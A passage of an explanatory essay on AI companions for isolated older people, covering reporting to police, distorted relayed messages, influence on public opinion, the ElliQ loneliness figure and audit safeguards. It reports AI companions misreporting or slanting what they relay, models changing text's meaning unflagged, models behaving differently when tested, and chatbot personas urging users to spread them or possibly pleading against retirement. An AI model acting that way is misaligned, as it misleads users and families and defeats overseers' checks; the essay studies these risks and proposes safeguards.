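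Both reporting a user to the police and failing to do so can have serious consequences. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for violent content, and the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, its 18-year-old owner allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI vice president Ann O’Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's minister for AI that human reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". The company has since relaxed its criteria and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it contacts the police. She wrote that it would report that account under the new criteria.

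Looser criteria would have flagged this case, but they would also flag more people who write violent fiction or rage at an employer and never hurt anyone. Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent people. If one user in a million were planning an attack, and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would flag about a thousand harmless people for each attacker. The Canadian government threatened a new law after the shooting, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes experts who urged caution to protect privacy. A visit from the police is also much more serious than a call from a friend, especially for someone who is confused or frightened when they arrive.

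### What people stop saying

All these figures apply only if people keep talking as before once they know about the reports. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI. They were very open with their companions, partly because the AI had no link to anyone they knew. One found it easier to confide in a bot that wouldn't judge her or be burdened by her problems. A companion that writes to a user's daughter loses that advantage. The oldest user interviewed was 44, and as far as the study shows, none had a companion that reported on them.

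The experiment in *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to testing this. An animated character on a screen interviewed 239 people about their health and feelings. The researchers told some of them that a computer ran the character and others that a person controlled it from another room, regardless of which was true. People who believed that no one was listening were less afraid to disclose things, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed more sadness.

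The effect can be large when honesty has consequences. In *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared American soldiers' answers on the army's routine health screening after a tour in Iraq with answers to the same questions on an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. They had careers to protect, and Dora might have a similar worry about being moved to a care home.

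Suppose half of the 100 people in crisis say nothing to their companions because they know who will be told. The detector still catches 90% of those who speak, but that is now only 45 people, and the other 55 go unnoticed. Testing the software on recorded conversations would show no change, because it can be just as accurate as before on what people still say.

Some people would instead tell the companion more. If Dora notices that the care worker comes only after bad nights, she has a reason to mention every bad night and perhaps to invent a few. It would be reasonable for her to want the visits, but the reports would make her look frailer than she is, and a daughter who read them for a year might start looking for a nursing home.

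Hiding the reports from people would keep them talking, but it would deceive them, and they might stop speaking openly for good after the first surprise visit. Asking for consent once, at the start, only partly solves this. Someone who agreed in January to share her "mood" may not be thinking of that agreement in June when she tells a doll that she is tired of living.

### Messages that somebody else wrote

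A companion that relays messages can attribute words to a person that she never said, which goes further than summarising her. Something like this happened on a large scale in the early 1990s, although no computer decided what to write.

Facilitated communication was a method for people who could not speak, many of whom had autism. A facilitator supported the person's hand or arm while the person pointed at letters. People who had been thought unable to read seemed to write fluent sentences, do schoolwork and tell their parents they loved them. Schools and care homes across the United States adopted the method, and few parents wanted to doubt it.

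Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested it in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*. They worked with nine facilitators and 12 people with autism, chosen because they were the most successful users of the method at their residential programme. The participants had to type the name of an everyday object in a picture. In some trials, the facilitator saw no picture. In others, the facilitator and participant each saw a picture the other couldn't see, so the facilitator didn't know whether the two were the same. In a third set, the participants typed without help.

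The participants typed correct names with a facilitator only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word sometimes named the picture that only the facilitator had seen. So the facilitators were writing the messages, and other controlled tests found the same. The facilitators sincerely believed that the words came from the person whose hand they held, and some were devastated by the results.

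By then the messages had changed how people saw the supposed writers and those around them. Some messages contained allegations of sexual abuse by parents. In Maine, the authorities took a teenage girl away from her parents because of such messages, until a similar picture test showed that the facilitator had written them.

Unlike these people, Dora can speak. If the companion turns "tell her I'm all right, the knee's the same" into three warm paragraphs, her daughter can ask about them on the telephone, and Dora can tell her she never said that. If the companion were their only means of contact, both the daughter's question and Dora's answer would pass through it. The parallel is closest for someone who has lost most of her speech after a stroke and answers by nodding at sentences the software proposes.

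Families judged the facilitated messages partly by whether they sounded like the person, and a companion would pass that test easily. It has years of Dora's talk to imitate, so a letter with her favourite sayings is poor evidence that she composed it. Like the facilitators, the companion's operator could be sincere and still see no reason to check who was writing the letters after watching Dora's daughter weep with gratitude over them.

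### The president's sickroom

On 2 October 1919, a stroke paralysed the left side of the American president, Woodrow Wilson. For months his wife, Edith, and his doctor, Cary Grayson, controlled almost everything that officials learned about him. Grayson told the press that the president had nervous exhaustion. When the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, asked whether the vice-president should take over, Grayson refused to certify that Wilson was disabled. The cabinet did not meet with Wilson again until April 1920.

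Edith Wilson also controlled what reached her husband. She read the papers that came for him, chose which he should see and gave him short versions. In her memoir she insisted she made no decisions on public affairs, except about "what was important and what was not" and when to bring it to him. Historians still disagree about how much she decided beyond that. But deciding what is important and when to pass it on is most of what Dora's companion does when it picks five news items or reduces her daughter's letter to two sentences.

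The Senate tried to check the reports. In December, two senators visited Wilson at the White House. One of them, Albert Fall, was a political opponent who doubted the reports. They found Wilson in bed with his paralysed arm under the covers. He shook hands with his good one, discussed Mexico and made a joke at Fall's expense. Fall then told reporters that the president's mind seemed sound. He had seen Wilson himself, but the household had arranged the time and setting.

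Kind advice from a companion could have the same effect. If the companion suggests that Dora's daughter call at ten in the morning, when Dora is rested, they will both enjoy the calls more. But the daughter may not find out for a year that her mother is often confused by evening.

The Wilson household had large advantages over a companion. Edith Wilson had the authority of a wife and Grayson that of a doctor, and an old friend of either might hesitate to call them liars. They also had a motive, because they wanted him to stay in office and feared that the truth would harm his recovery. The secret still leaked within months, because a president's absence is conspicuous and many people wanted to know how he was, including the Senate, which sent two senators to check on him. Dora's absence would attract far less attention.

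### When a false report starts to look true

The companion writes in its Friday report that Dora doesn't want visitors. The neighbour hears this from the care worker and stops dropping in, and Dora's daughter puts off a trip to see her. The next month, the companion can truthfully report that Dora had no visitors and spent most of her time with it. The second report seems to confirm the first to anyone who read both.

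An empty month doesn't show that Dora wanted to be alone, since we would expect the same if she longed for company and everyone had stayed away because of the report.

People could easily count the same report twice without noticing. Suppose Dora's daughter starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that her mother would rather be left alone, and trusts the companion to be right 90% of the time. When the companion reports that Dora wants to be left alone, the daughter's belief rises to 69%. Then she hears that the neighbour no longer visits. She thinks this would be 80% likely if her mother wanted solitude and 30% likely if she didn't, so her belief rises to 86%. But the neighbour stopped because of the same report, so she has counted one misunderstood remark about washing hair as two pieces of evidence. The neighbour can make the same mistake when he hears that the daughter isn't coming either.

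Nobody tells Dora about the report, so she knows only that people have stopped visiting. She may conclude that they are tired of her and start calling them less. If she mentions this to a companion that tends to agree with her, it may tell her that she is right to feel hurt. Her daughter then notices that Dora is calling less and takes it as another sign that she wants to be left alone. Dora and her daughter now have false beliefs about each other, and their behavior reinforces both beliefs.

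The report may even come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it correct. *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior* (Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid, 1977) describes an experiment in which 51 pairs of students who had never met, each a man and a woman, talked by telephone. Each man had a photograph that was supposedly of his partner but showed somebody else, whom most people found either attractive or unattractive. Listeners who heard only the women's side of the conversations rated women as warmer and more sociable if their partners expected them to be attractive. The women did not know about the photographs, so they were probably responding to how the men treated them.

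That was a small study of students in ten-minute conversations, and it used photographs rather than care reports. Still, a neighbour who has the report in mind could easily stand at Dora's door, ask whether she needs anything, and keep his coat on. Dora might then think he is in a hurry and not offer him coffee. After a winter of such visits, she might honestly say she would rather have no visitors, and even a perfectly accurate companion would report that.

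In the milder version of the example, Dora's daughter could stop all this in the first week by phoning Dora to ask whether she wants visitors, instead of assuming the answer. If the companion is the sole mediator, that call can't happen, and "does not want visitors" gives the care worker a reason to stay away. The false line about not eating would at least have led someone to bring Dora food, but the line about visitors is the mistake in that Friday report most likely to prevent its own correction.

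The same loop can also work in Dora's favour. If the companion had told the neighbour that she enjoyed his last visit, he might have come more often and stayed longer, and she might have become better company. This could have happened even if the companion had exaggerated how much she enjoyed the visit.

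## Could companions shape public opinion?

A false report about Dora misleads only the few people who know her. To affect public opinion, a companion would need a user the public cares about, very many users, users who repeat its messages, or officials who turn its reports into a statistic. The last has already happened, and a misleading figure about ElliQ has circulated since 2023. The evidence for the other three is weaker, although the famous user has a good precedent from long before AI.

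### One famous person and one witness

The public might hear about an astronaut on the way to Mars, or a former president under house arrest, only through that person's AI companion. No AI system is known to have been in this position, but Napoleon's last human companions came close.

Britain exiled Napoleon to the South Atlantic island of St Helena in 1815, and he died there in 1821. British officials read his letters and restricted his visitors. Emmanuel de Las Cases, who had served at his court, shared the first part of his exile and wrote down what he said. The island's governor, Hudson Lowe, expelled Las Cases in 1816 and kept his papers. Las Cases got them back only after Napoleon's death, and in 1823 he published the *Mémorial de Sainte-Hélène*, which became one of the best-selling French books of the century. It describes a Napoleon who loved liberty, wanted peace, and fought mainly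 because other monarchs forced him to. In 1848, French voters elected Napoleon's nephew president with almost three-quarters of the vote. The surname alone would have won him many of those votes, but the book had helped keep Napoleon's legend alive.

Rival accounts did little to correct this one at first. Napoleon's Irish doctor, Barry O'Meara, published his a year before Las Cases and also blamed Lowe for treating Napoleon cruelly, so the first two accounts largely supported each other. General Gaspard Gourgaud, who had also lived in the house, often described Napoleon as bored and bad-tempered in his private diary, but it was not published until 1899. The most direct check is a copy the British made of Las Cases's papers while they held them. Historians found it in the British Library and published it in 2017. It is much shorter than the *Mémorial* and lacks many of Napoleon's most famous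 remarks, so Las Cases probably added them later.

Having several witnesses helped little at first because the early ones all wanted the public to admire the same man. A companion's recordings could be a better check than any diary, but the operator would normally hold them and might have the only copy.

Napoleon also knew that Las Cases was writing for posterity, and he talked accordingly, so some of the slant came from Napoleon himself. A companion that tends to agree with its user could help a vain user slant the record in the same way. Readers of the *Mémorial* knew that its author was devoted to Napoleon and could allow for that, but people reading a companion's account might take it for a neutral log.

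### Many users moved in one direction

Suppose a million users of the same companion vote in an election, and the companion raises the share of them who choose candidate A by 2 percentage points. A gains 20,000 votes:

*extra votes = voting users × change in share = 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000*

If all these people would otherwise have voted for A's only opponent, the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000 votes. This is enough to decide some elections. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. But a million users spread evenly across American voters would include only about 32,000 in Georgia, and 2% of those is about 630 people.

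A shift of 2 points is in line with older research. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of the early language model GPT-3, cited evidence that propaganda and misinformation shifted vote share by 1 to 2 points, often after only minutes of television a week. It argued that a companion's effect might be closer to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse, because persuasion had been limited by a shortage of personal attention. The essay estimated a 30% chance that such companions would become possible well before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called its own figures "very made-up".

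The 20,000 votes also depend on all million companions leaning the same way. Suppose instead that each has its own slant, which is equally likely to favour either candidate. Almost all the effects cancel, and a typical result is a net gain of about 20 votes for one side. In general, for *n* voting users, an effect of size *d* and *k* unrelated slants that each reach equally many users:

*typical net effect = d × n / √k*

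| Unrelated slants | Users who share each one | Typical net effect, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 |

A town with ten brands of companion belongs in the first row, rather than the second, if all ten run on the same language model and inherit its slant.

Several things would make the real effect smaller. If only 60% of a million users vote, the 20,000 votes become 12,000. Persuasion also fades. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect was left after five to ten months. If that happened here, the 12,000 would fall to 1,800. A companion could avoid this by making its case again the day before the vote, but the other candidate's supporters can campaign that day too, and most users will hear them.

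Few users are so isolated that they have no other sources of information. If all 900 ElliQ users in New York voted and the robot shifted their vote by 2 percentage points, 18 votes would change. The same shift among users of the 14,500 Hyodol dolls in South Korea would change 290. So the people whom a companion could influence most are too few to change a national election, while the hundreds of millions who use general chatbots have other sources. But 18 votes could easily settle a local decision, such as whether Dora's town keeps its evening bus.

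### A private channel for propaganda

*AI Companions*, an essay from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, argues that governments should prepare now for propaganda delivered through companions. According to the essay, Character.ai has 20 million monthly users in the United States, and the Chinese app Maoxiang has tens of millions. Users confide in these products and may come to trust them. The essay calls the conversation a "hermetically sealed ecosystem" because only the user and the AI can see it. Fact-checkers can't answer a claim they never hear about, and a user whom the companion has helped through a bad year may not believe the fact-checkers anyway.

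Surveys give some support to the point about trust. Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* draws on surveys of about 1,000 people across 70 countries in each round. 43% of respondents used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly. Half trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, yet respondents rated AI companies as less trustworthy than traditional corporations. A state or party that people distrust might therefore be more persuasive through a companion than under its own name. But the surveys did not measure whether people who trust a chatbot change their vote because of it.

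The argument also conflates two meanings of "sealed." Outsiders can't see propaganda in a private conversation, but the user can still get information from elsewhere. Someone who hears a false story from a companion may later see a correct one on television. The channel is sealed in both senses only for someone like Dora in the stricter version of her example.

There is little evidence that anyone has used companions this way. Even the USC essay says that spreading disinformation through them "has yet to take form", and no well-documented campaign was publicly known by October 2026. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions led it to make a political claim, but Grok is a general chatbot and the claim appeared mostly in public. According to The Robot Report, the videos that New York's Office for the Aging can send to ElliQ users are about available services.

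The best-known foreign effort tries to influence chatbots through the web pages they draw on. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of about 5%, mainly on obscure questions that few more reliable sites had covered. Neither test involved companions or measured whether users believed the answers.

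The lack of known cases doesn't rule out small campaigns, which could easily go undetected because private conversations are hard to study. A campaign large enough to swing an election would be harder to hide. If it reached a million users and only one in 10,000 noticed and complained, there would be a hundred complaints, probably with screenshots. This reasoning works best for crude propaganda, since a slight tilt in the choice of news would prompt few complaints.

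### Users who campaign for a companion

Companions can also reach the public through people who speak up for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, protests led it to restore the model for paying users within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Clubic calculates as 800,000 people. Some users in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT, wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

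The campaign continued after the model's removal. On 7 October 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the proposal covers neither the training data nor the training methods.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its retirement. The paper itself interprets users' protests against GPT-4o's retirement as grief over a lost attachment. The protests alone don't show that GPT-4o got its users to defend it, because people also defend products that can't ask for help. In 1985, for example, protests by fans led Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe within three months.

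The posts suggest people had several reasons for protesting. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the first protests, Huiqian Lai found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, in 13%. Allowing for overlap, about two-thirds of the posts showed neither. Many objected that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed about 57,400 posts and classed 15% as mainly about experiences with GPT-4o and 11% as about collective action.

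These studies counted what people posted, so they can't show what GPT-4o had said to those people beforehand. The demand for a choice of models seems to be the users' own, because customers make such demands of many companies. A plea that the model doesn't want to die would be more suspicious, though a frightened user might have raised the subject first. To find out who raised it, researchers would need the whole conversation, and they would also need to know whether the model made similar pleas to people who hadn't mentioned its retirement.

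The protests changed OpenAI's decision for six months, but there is little sign that they changed the opinions of people who didn't use GPT-4o. They might still matter politically. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that regulators have to act before many people become attached to a system, because attached users will resist changes to it. A million voters devoted to a product could be a useful lobby for its maker, whatever the product tells them about other subjects.

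### Texts that an AI wrote

In the GPT-4o campaign, people mostly seem to have argued for a model in their own name. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes users, largely on Reddit, who instead posted texts that their chatbots had written. These users, mostly of GPT-4o, believed that they had awakened a conscious personality in the chatbot, and they gave it a name. The texts included manifestos for AI rights and prompts meant to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots. Sometimes two users pasted in replies from their chatbots so that the AI personas could talk to each other.

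Here the model evidently wrote many of the words, but it is unclear who originated the message. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is secretly awake has supplied the idea, and a model that tends to agree may just develop it. Users also decided to publish the texts. However, Lopez reported that the personas of users who apparently had not met shared themes, such as spirals and recursion. This suggests the model contributed some of the content, although the users could also have picked it up from one another's posts.

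Lopez called the personas parasitic because they got people to do things that helped the personas spread. This description can hold even if the AI doesn't want anything. A chain letter has no aims, but letters with instructions to make copies keep circulating because people copy them. Similarly, among the thousands of odd texts that chatbots produce, those that encourage users to post them will be easiest to find on Reddit.

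For the same reason, Lopez's examples can't show how common this is. She looked for users who posted, and people who had similar conversations and told nobody wouldn't appear. Nor is it known how well the prompts spread. If every user who posts one leads an average of *r* others to do the same, and *r* is below 1, the eventual number of people posting is:

*total = starting number / (1 − r)*

With an *r* of 0.5, a thousand users become two thousand and the spread stops. If *r* is above 1, the spread continues until no receptive people are left. No one has measured *r*. The students in Beijing who read uncensored news passed little of it on to their roommates, which suggests that even important information can have a low *r*. Texts that give readers a devoted friend might have a higher one.

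A very isolated person is also poorly placed to spread a companion's message. Dora hears few voices besides her companion's, which may make her easier to convince, but she has hardly anyone to convince in turn. A lonely person who spends the day on Reddit is better placed to spread it.

### The claim that ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%

People who never repeat a companion's words can still influence what the public believes, because officials may count their answers. In August 2023, New York's Office for the Aging announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%. The Altamont Enterprise reported in *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* that the state's report was based on 800 users. But according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), the sample was 107 people.

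The figure appears to be the share of people whose loneliness fell, rather than the amount it fell by. The office's director, Greg Olsen, told Fortune that 95% of users had reported feeling less lonely. If 100 people each started with a loneliness score of 50 and 95 of them improved by one point, 95% would be less lonely, but average loneliness would have fallen by less than 2%.

ElliQ itself probably asked New York's 107 users the questions. They overlapped with a group of 173 users in several programmes whom the robot surveyed after at least 30 days in their homes, according to Broadbent and colleagues. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on another machine. Those participants had only just started using the computer,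 whereas many of ElliQ's early test users considered it a friend, so they might have been even more polite.

The choice of respondents probably made the results look better too. People who gave up on the robot within a month could not take part. Of the 278 users who received the survey, 173 completed it, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not. In a blog post for the maker, *The Results Are In*, Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the 173 respondents. That would be 166 people, or 60% of those who received the survey. The share among all 278 is unknown, but it could be much lower.

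Broadbent and colleagues report a lower figure for what seems to be the same survey, with 80% agreeing or strongly agreeing that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The maker may also have counted people who agreed only slightly, but neither source explains the difference.

Neither source describes a comparison group. Some people would have become less lonely even without a robot, for instance as they recovered from a bereavement. Others might have benefited just as much from a weekly phone call. The survey also asked people to judge the robot's effect themselves, which is harder than reporting how lonely they feel today.

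Intuition Robotics' co-founder, Dor Skuler, co-wrote the paper, and the company's software collected the usage data. Elizabeth Broadbent, the lead author, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had primarily run the study itself. Demaitre's article also mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none and calls for randomised trials. The company had a commercial interest in a good result and chose a method that was likely to produce one, though this doesn't mean that it invented the answers.

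The stronger wording is still being repeated. A CBS News report on New York's programme repeated the state's claim of a "95% reduction in loneliness and isolation". In March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* that Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, would offer ElliQ. The release cites a local pilot in which 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness. It also says that 43% reported feeling "safer, less lonely, and less anxious", but does not explain how the two figures fit together.

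ElliQ may well help people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of another care robot with 60 older people living alone, half of whom had no robot. Loneliness fell more in the group with the robot. Some groups of Hyodol users had lower loneliness scores afterwards, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Better evidence on ElliQ may be coming. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch were recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks, according to Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). The announcement repeats the 95% figure but attributes it to the maker. It mentions no comparison group, and the study mainly aims to learn how people use the robot. New York could run a stronger test by choosing at random which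 of the roughly 300 people on its waiting list get the next robots, and having someone other than ElliQ ask both groups how lonely they are.

A large sample alone would not solve the problem. Suppose Dora's town has 500 companions that each score their user's mood from 0 to 100. If each score is off by about 20 points in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by less than 1. But if every companion scores its user 5 points too high, perhaps because people are polite to it, the average is also 5 points too high, and adding more residents doesn't correct it. The council sees a precise figure, concludes that people living alone are doing well and cuts the care workers' visits, which makes it less likely to find out that the figure was wrong.

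## How could the influence be detected and limited?

The council that cut its care workers' visits trusted a score that nobody outside the company had checked. An outsider could check that score, and much of what a companion says to its user, without seeing the company's software. They would control what goes into the companion and compare it with what comes out.

### Giving many users the same news

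Suppose an auditor sets up 200 simulated users, each a program that plays an older person living alone. She gives each user's companion the same 100 local news items. Half favour the plan to stop the evening bus and half oppose it, and she has matched the two halves for length, date and importance. Each companion picks five items to read out, which makes 1,000 choices. Without a slant, about 500 of those choices should be items that favour the plan.

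Chance will upset that balance a little. If the choices are independent, a companion with no slant will stay within this distance of 50% about 95% of the time:

*margin ≈ 1 / √(number of items chosen)*

For 1,000 items, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a result of 56% would be good evidence of a slant. For the five items Dora hears in one morning, the margin is 45 points, and after a month it is still 8. She couldn't do the calculation anyway, because she never learns what the companion left out.

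200 copies of one program will often make the same choice from the same list, so their choices aren't independent. The auditor should repeat the test with many different sets of news.

The auditor can also look for the cause of a slant by changing one thing at a time. If users who complain about the plan hear more against it, and users who like it hear more in its favour, the companion is probably telling people what they want to hear. If everyone hears more in its favour, the cause is more likely to be the operator's instructions or the underlying model, and running the model without those instructions would help to show which. She can test letters in the same way, by sending every companion a letter with four weary remarks and six cheerful ones and counting how many of each reach the user.

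A companion may behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. The operator could also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Buying ordinary devices anonymously and having volunteers live with them would reduce these risks, but it is much slower and more expensive.

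### Tracking what users come to believe

An audit of this kind shows what a companion tells people, but not whether they believe it. To find that out, researchers would need a trial that gives everyone the same companion and randomly assigns half of them to hear an ordinary radio bulletin through it instead of news the companion chooses. This would be cleaner than comparing people who have a companion with people who don't, which would mix up the effect of the companion's news with the effect of its company.

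An interviewer, rather than the companion, would ask both groups about local plans before the trial and every few months afterwards. The researchers could run a similar comparison with family messages, where some users hear the full text and others hear the companion's summary. In this comparison, they could also check users' answers with the family. If Dora says her daughter would rather she didn't call, they can ask the daughter.

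Such a trial would have to be large. If people's ratings typically vary by 25 points around the average, two groups of 450 would give researchers about an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That would take all 900 of New York's ElliQ robots. Adjusting for each person's first rating could improve those odds somewhat, but researchers might still miss a slant of a point or two.

The interviewer would also be a second source of information. Somebody who hears every three months that there are two views about the evening bus may start to ask about the other view. The researchers could deal with this by interviewing some participants only at the end.

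### Testing what a companion reports

With small changes, the picture tests that exposed facilitated communication would work on a companion. A visitor puts a false dentist's appointment in the companion's calendar and switches the companion off. The visitor then shows Dora a picture of a parrot, switches the companion back on, and asks her to use it to tell her daughter about the picture. If the message to her daughter mentions the parrot, something Dora said got through. If it describes a trip to the dentist, the companion wrote it from its own data.

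A single picture of a parrot can't show whether the companion leaves things out, so the visitor could agree with Dora on ten things to report, some cheerful and some worrying, and see which ones the companion passes on. A separate sensor could check what the companion says about her sleep. If Dora has dementia, the visitor should also ask her about the picture directly, because she may have forgotten it before the companion could distort it.

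Another way to test for bias is to change one fact about the person. Rickman did this with care records, swapping only the person's sex. An auditor could swap Dora's sex in a transcript of her week, or change only the party she votes for, and see whether the companion calls the person "agitated" in one version and "lively" in the other.

These swaps need care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI models that assess emergency patients, took three useful precautions. It left out conditions such as pregnancy, for which changing the patient's sex would make the record implausible. It tested sex and first name separately as well as together, since a name can also suggest race. It also measured how much a model's answers varied when the record stayed the same, because models can give different answers to the same input even on their most predictable setting. If a companion's summaries of the same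 transcript recommend a visit 60% of the time one day and 55% the next, a 5-point gap between men and women is weak evidence of bias.

People also disagree about what counts as bias. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared the answers AI gave to paired questions that differed only in details about the patient. They found bias at a pooled rate of 26%, but the rate differed significantly between graders. A town that hired only one grader could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result depending on whom it chose.

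### What existing benchmarks measure

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that occur when people bond with an AI. The researchers classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models they tested, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The models also differed in which sensitive subjects they handled with more distance, so a town could change how its companions treat a grieving resident by changing suppliers. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

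*CompanionBench* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for boundaries. A companion gets the lowest score if it fosters dependence or coldly tells a distressed user to consult a professional. To get the top score, it has to stay with the person in a crisis, direct them to real help without inventing a hotline number, and avoid promises such as "I'll always be here".

For sycophancy and manipulation, the most informative results come from the tests on quarrels and goodbyes described earlier. Kran and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) adds a test that is closer to measuring outward reports. Some of its 660 prompts are requests to reword a text, which check whether the model changes the meaning without flagging the change. The models did this in 79% of cases, the highest rate for any manipulative behaviour in the benchmark. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and because other AI models judged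 the replies, some of the changes they counted may have been trivial.

None of these tests covers months of conversation or measures what a companion sends to relatives. A companion could get a perfect score on all of them and still read Dora only the weary remarks from her daughter's letters.

### Safeguards

Tests can show that something is wrong, but Dora also needs protection between tests. The most obvious is a second source, which can correct false beliefs on both sides. It can be as cheap as a telephone that displays the caller's words as text. However, as the arithmetic of the two sources showed, a source she hears once a week may not fully undo what the companion has told her every day. She also has to use it. A standing call on Sundays is better than a call when something seems wrong, because whether something seems wrong depends on the companion's reports.

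On a Mars mission, where live calls are impossible, the agency could send families' full recorded messages to each astronaut's tablet, bypassing the companion. A second source of information helps someone with dementia less, because she may not remember what either source told her.

Regular human visits catch what the companion misses or misreports, provided visitors don't come only when a report prompts them to. Visits are expensive, but a town can learn whether its reports are reliable without visiting everyone each week. Suppose 500 residents have companions and the town visits a random 5% of them every week, regardless of the reports. At an hour each, these 25 visits take less time than one full-time job. If 1% of apparently good weeks hide a crisis, a year's 1,300 visits should find about 13 crises that checking alerts would miss because they produced no alert.

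Each resident would wait an average of about 20 weeks between random visits, so the visits would be much more useful for measuring the problem than for protecting any one person. Visitors should also come at different times of day, or they may only see a resident at her best. No one can visit a crew on its way to Mars, so the nearest substitute is for crewmates to check on one another.

Letting Dora check and correct her report would deal with misunderstandings such as "Does not want visitors". The companion could read it to her on Friday morning, which would take a few minutes. She might delete something true, such as a fall that she fears will put her in a home, so her correction should go beside the original sentence, where the care worker can read both. The report she hears also has to be the one that goes out, but she cannot compare them if the companion is her sole mediator. A paper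 copy from the care worker would let her do so. If Dora had dementia, she might sincerely correct a sentence that was right.

Putting the original words beside each summary would help a reader judge the companion's wording. With clips, the care worker could clear up the lines about visitors and food in seconds. But clips wouldn't explain a "low mood" that the software inferred from silence. They also wouldn't restore the missing complaint about the knee, because the summary has no sentence about it to attach a clip to. A line such as "3 of 41 health remarks included" would at least show how much the companion had left out. Clips would also reduce Dora's privacy somewhat, since people tell a companion things in a tone they wouldn't use with a care worker.

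An operator could also use separate systems for companionship and reporting. One device would chat with Dora and pass on nothing she said, while a fall sensor and a weekly questionnaire would supply the report. Dora would know which of them reported on her, and the company would no longer get better reports by making her fonder of its product. But some warnings would never arrive. The woman who told her Hyodol doll that she wanted to die got help because the same system handled companionship and reporting. An exception for immediate danger would keep most of that benefit, but the companion would then be reporting on the user again, and she would have to be told. Separation also achieves little if both systems run on the same model for the same company, or if the user can't remember which is which.

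Finally, an outside auditor could examine the companion's logs for a slant that no single user could notice, such as a change in the operator's instructions that tilts the news in 500 homes on the same day. The logs would have to include the conversations, the operator's instructions, the model version and all the news items the model could have chosen.

The operator might alter the logs before the auditor arrives. A chain of digital fingerprints makes this easy to detect:

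*today's fingerprint = H(today's entries, yesterday's fingerprint)*

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter of the text changes. The operator sends the auditor each day's code. If the operator later rewrites an entry from March, the codes for that day and every later day will no longer match the auditor's copies. Matching codes prove that nobody has changed the entries since the codes were sent, but not that the entries were accurate or complete when the companion made them. Years of stored intimate conversation would also be a target for theft, so an auditor should see names and full transcripts only for a small sample of users who have agreed.

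### Privacy, protection and consent

Nearly every safeguard that lets others see more of Dora's life also has a drawback for her. Clips and logs make errors easier to find, but they may make her less candid, as the soldiers were when their health screening wasn't anonymous. If she had complete privacy, though, no one would learn of a crisis.

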